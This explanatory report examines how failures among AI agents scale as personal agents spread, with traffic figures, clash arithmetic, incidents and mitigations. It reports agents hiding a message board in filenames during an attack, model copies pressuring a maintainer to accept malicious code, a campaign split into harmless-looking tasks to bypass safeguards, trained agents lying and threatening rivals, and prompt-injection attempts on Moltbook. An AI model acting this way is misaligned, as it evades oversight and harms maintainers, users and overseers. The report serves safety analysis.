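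Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the US and Canada on September 8, 2026. A few weeks later, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. By October 21, more than 10 million people had set it up, and a quarter of them, or about 2.5 million, used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

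OpenAI first offered its personal agents, called Dots, only to Pro subscribers, partly because they need a lot of computing power, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to its Plus plan worldwide. They are also on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. But many people with access may never use them.

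Web traffic is another common measure. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported in June that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content, according to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. This figure counts requests, so one agent that checks a price every minute adds as much as 1,440 agents that each check once a day.

In August, Cloudflare's chief financial officer predicted that bots could generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"*. If human traffic stayed the same, automated traffic would have to grow about 740-fold to reach that ratio. Cloudflare promotes deals in which crawlers pay for access, so it has a commercial interest in such forecasts.

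In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on software tools that agents can connect to through a standard called MCP. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Tools built for agents are probably an extreme case, and these figures don't measure what share of all code changes agents make.

Even a direct count of agents can be a poor guide to how many people are behind them. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents.

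None of these figures measures density. If Muse's 2.5 million daily users all sent their agents to different shops, the agents would hardly interact. If 20,000 of those agents, less than 1% of the total, tried to buy 5,000 concert tickets, there would be one ticket for every four agents. Some services are already preparing for such crowding. The restaurant-booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

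### A tenfold increase in agents

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 agents share an environment and have 20 interaction failures a month, or 0.2 per agent. If the number of agents rises to 1,000, the result depends on the scaling exponent:

| Scaling exponent | Failures a month | Failures per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Failures would be expected to grow with the square of the number of agents (an exponent of 2) if the agents met by chance in an environment of fixed size, as the simulated aircraft did, but only in proportion to the number of agents (an exponent of 1) if the environment grew in step with them.

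Failures can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of agents (an exponent of 0.5) only if conditions improve as agents are added. If the chance of a collision between two agents is inversely proportional to the number of files they share, a tenfold increase in agents would have to come with about a 32-fold increase in files. Better safeguards could have the same effect. Routine routing updates at four internet backbone networks grew with an exponent of about 0.5.

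The highest estimate in the table is 32 times the lowest. For a hundredfold increase, which is roughly what Meta is preparing for, the highest would be 1,000 times the lowest. A projection is therefore of little use unless the mechanism is known. Projections from all three exponents would also miss any threshold beyond which a service suddenly fails.

### When speed or similarity matters more than numbers

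Suppose the agents edit 1,000 files and choose one at random each time. A clash happens when one agent saves a file while another is still editing it. If n agents each make r edits an hour and each edit takes w hours, the expected number of clashes an hour is

n(n − 1)r²w / 1,000

If n agents each make r edits an hour, they make nr edits an hour in total. During an edit that lasts w hours, the other agents save (n − 1)rw files on average, and one in 1,000 of those saves is to the file being edited.

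| Agents | Edits per agent per hour | Time per edit | What else changes | Clashes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 minute | Nothing | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 minute | Nothing | 266 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 minute | 10,000 files | 27 |
| 100 | 40 | 1 minute | Nothing | 264 |
| 100 | 40 | 6 seconds | Nothing | 26 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 minute | A tenth of edits go to one file | 29 |

Making each agent ten times as busy causes almost as many clashes as having ten times as many agents. If the agents also finish each edit ten times as fast, most of those clashes disappear, because each file is open for less time.

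The last row shows the effect of similarity between agents. If they send a tenth of their edits to the same file, clashes rise elevenfold, as much as they would with about 330 agents. The duplicate branch names in Anthropic's experiment suggest that copies of one model could easily be more alike than that.

### Which older results carry over

The formula for clashes, the limits on a server's capacity, and the danger of reacting strongly to outdated information apply equally to simple scripts and language models. Language-model agents have already run into the last two, in the cases of the flooded job queue and the group dinners ordered before an agent had read its messages.

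The measured rates are much harder to apply to language-model agents. Conflicts between Wikipedia bots were rare, but those bots had narrow tasks and known owners. Internet routing stayed stable partly because networks had a financial reason to prefer routes that don't conflict, and because routers wait before announcing another change. A shopping agent may have no similar reason to behave predictably and no timer to slow it down.

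Recent tests of language-model agents can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of other agents. Six months later it might compete with dozens of agents that come from many providers and have adapted their strategies. Repeating the test regularly would help, but each result would still apply only to the conditions at the time.

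### The case that language-model agents will do worse

Unlike bots with fixed rules, language-model agents can recruit other agents. Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual member has. Anderson's review *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) argues that three incidents have since borne out such warnings.

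In their attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board by writing messages in the filenames of an internal software system they had broken into. They shared attack methods there, which may have let some agents succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

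In the second incident, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated through public code repositories while the UK AI Security Institute was testing them separately. Some used accounts that other agents had created, and the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and assign them to other Claude agents. This bypassed safeguards that checked each task separately.

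Anderson concludes that testing agents one at a time can't establish that a group of them is safe. The incidents support this, but they don't show that failures become more common as the number of agents grows. The review includes them because they involved several agents, and it doesn't compare their number with the number of groups that worked normally. The GTG-1002 campaign was what its human organisers wanted, so it was misuse more than an interaction failure.

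The Hugging Face attack is also unclear evidence about peer influence. Anderson points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found the hidden board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests.

A second argument is that many agents run on a few models, so something that misleads one agent may also mislead thousands of others. Anderson describes two ways this could happen. A harmful idea could pass from agent to agent, or many agents could react badly to the same feature of a shared environment, such as a file in a company's main codebase. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the first route and found the risk easy to reduce at present, though Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

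Anthropic has seen copies of a model fail together. In a repeated game where players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, its agents settled on the same strategy and all cheated at once, lowering all their scores. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

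Personal agents also have access to more systems than most earlier bots. Muse can connect to its user's email and calendar, and Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords. An agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions might obey them and pass them on to other agents. Reid and colleagues report that one assessment of Moltbook found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours. Sixty were copies of one post, so the number of separate attackers was probably much smaller.

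The most speculative argument in Anderson's review is that rogue groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their test.

### The case that language-model agents will do better

Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other for over two years because, unlike language-model agents, neither could read a complaint or propose a compromise. In Anthropic's experiment with contradictory tasks, nearly all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, and most runs with Mythos models or Opus 4.8 settled within two hours.

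Newer models are also better at detecting unreliable partners. Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which road to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch a lie by comparing them. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's route accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

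De Marzo and colleagues' experiments also support this projection, since more capable models could reach agreement in larger groups. Anthropic predicts that groups of agents that specialise and coordinate will come to outperform agents working separately at finding security flaws. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for messages between customers' agents and businesses' agents. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, expects more businesses to take part once agents have shown that they can operate safely.

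A common standard could prevent some misunderstandings, for example about whether a customer has placed an order or only asked for a price. It wouldn't relieve shortages, such as when there are too few concert tickets, and it wouldn't help agents that have to act before they can exchange messages.

In the experiment with contradictory tasks, Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anderson emphasises the sabotage, while an optimist would emphasise the truces. A truce after two hours helps little if the damage takes seconds, but it would be much better than a dispute that lasts two years.

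It also isn't safe to assume that each new model will coordinate better than the last, because training that prevents one kind of failure can cause another. According to Anderson, when Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under a coordinator helped make them defer to one another in the Hugging Face attack.

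The evidence for improvement is strongest for small groups that have time to talk and weakest for large groups competing for something scarce, where understanding the other agents may not help. Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different instructions and run on different companies' models. That would reduce correlated failures, but how much depends on how varied the agents turn out to be.

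### Which measures address which failures

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who can set the rules. One organisation can control all its own agents, and several organisations can agree on rules for a marketplace they share. On the open internet, nobody has authority over every agent.

Separate workspaces are easiest to provide within one organisation. They stop agents from overwriting one another's files and, as the CAID coding system showed, can make extra agents helpful where they would otherwise be a hindrance. The agents still have to reconcile their changes later. The method also works only for things that can be copied, so it cannot be used for a restaurant table or a place in a queue.

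A coordinator can prevent duplicated work and make one agent responsible for checks that others might skip. Paliskara and colleagues' coordinator outperformed teams in all four settings, but appointing a chief executive made little difference to Anthropic's game-building swarms. If agents work for rival companies, the companies would first have to agree on a coordinator they all trust.

Rate limits address overload, but a limit on each agent doesn't cap the total. If each agent may send one request a second, 1,000 agents can send 1,000. A limit on total requests protects the server however many agents there are, but each agent's share shrinks as more arrive. If the server divides that total equally between accounts, someone with 88 accounts gets 88 shares. Rate limits can also block useful messages, as route damping did when it hid lasting repairs.

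Reid and colleagues also suggest automatic pauses when total use passes a threshold, which operators should keep secret so that agents can't exploit it. For example, when China used trading pauses with a known threshold, traders had a reason to sell before the market reached it.

Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action to prevent rapid market swings. They describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest seller, which then raises its price, so they all switch again. A delay would slow this cycle and give people time to step in, but it would also make each decision more out of date when it took effect, a problem the server-room controllers had. It would be safer to make agents observe the effect of one action before deciding on the next.

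Charging for access reduces demand when capacity is scarce, but the effect depends on what the operator charges for. Meta plans to collect a fee from businesses when Muse helps complete a sale. An agent that checks a shop's stock 1,000 times before buying would then generate the same fee as one that checks once. A small charge for each attempt would discourage repeated checking, but it would favour users who can afford more attempts. It also wouldn't stop two agents from overwriting the same file.

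Identifying agents makes several of these measures easier to enforce. If a service can link accounts to a person, it can limit the person instead of the account. Some payment systems already do part of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and banks involved in a purchase see that an agent made it.

No widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents in general, and people who run agents on their own computers can decline to register them. Wikipedia's bot approval has the same weakness. A penalty such as Resy's may make this weakness worse, because a user would lose an account if their agent identified itself.

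Incident reporting can reveal failures that no single organisation would recognise. If a harmful instruction passes through agents at ten companies, each company might notice only one strange request. Reid and colleagues recommend shared, tamper-evident logs so that investigators can reconstruct the whole chain. Reporting doesn't prevent the first failure, but it would help fill the gap in data on density if each report included how many agents were active, what they did and how much capacity they shared.

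### Whether voluntary restraint can work

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint doesn't protect a shared resource, because an organisation whose agents hold back will quickly lose out to others whose agents take more. They conclude that a marketplace has to enforce limits on everyone.

Suppose ten agents fish from a lake that holds 100 fish. Each night the remaining fish double in number, up to 100. If each agent takes five a day, 50 remain and the lake refills overnight. Now suppose one agent takes 15 a day while the other nine still take five.

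| Day | Fish in the morning | Unrestrained agent's catch | Other nine agents' catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 0 |

If the unrestrained agent fishes first each day, it ends up with 45 fish and the others average about 13, so the restrained agents lose out, as Reid and colleagues predict. But if everyone had taken five a day, each agent would have had 45 fish by day nine and could have kept fishing indefinitely. Taking more therefore makes sense only for an agent that cares about the short term, wants to beat its rivals, or expects another agent to empty the lake anyway.

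The evidence that Reid and colleagues cite doesn't fully test their claim. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, even though they could have sustained it. This shows that agents often fail to hold back, but not that agents which do hold back lose to the rest. Anthropic's truces don't test this either, because all the agents in a run were copies of the same model. A direct test would mix the two kinds of agent in different proportions and measure how well each did.

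Voluntary cooperation can last when it benefits the party that adopts it. Internet routing partly supports this. Many networks burden others by splitting their address blocks, but they also follow stabilising rules that save them money. Cooperation is much less likely to last when a rival can immediately take whatever one agent leaves, as with concert tickets or places in a queue.

Enforcement doesn't always require a central authority. Reid and colleagues cite older findings that people can sustain shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. In the lake example, a limit of five fish per agent would work if the others enforced it from the start. If they stopped the unrestrained agent only after the first day, the lake would hold 80 fish the next morning, and all ten agents would have to limit themselves to three each that day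 for it to refill.
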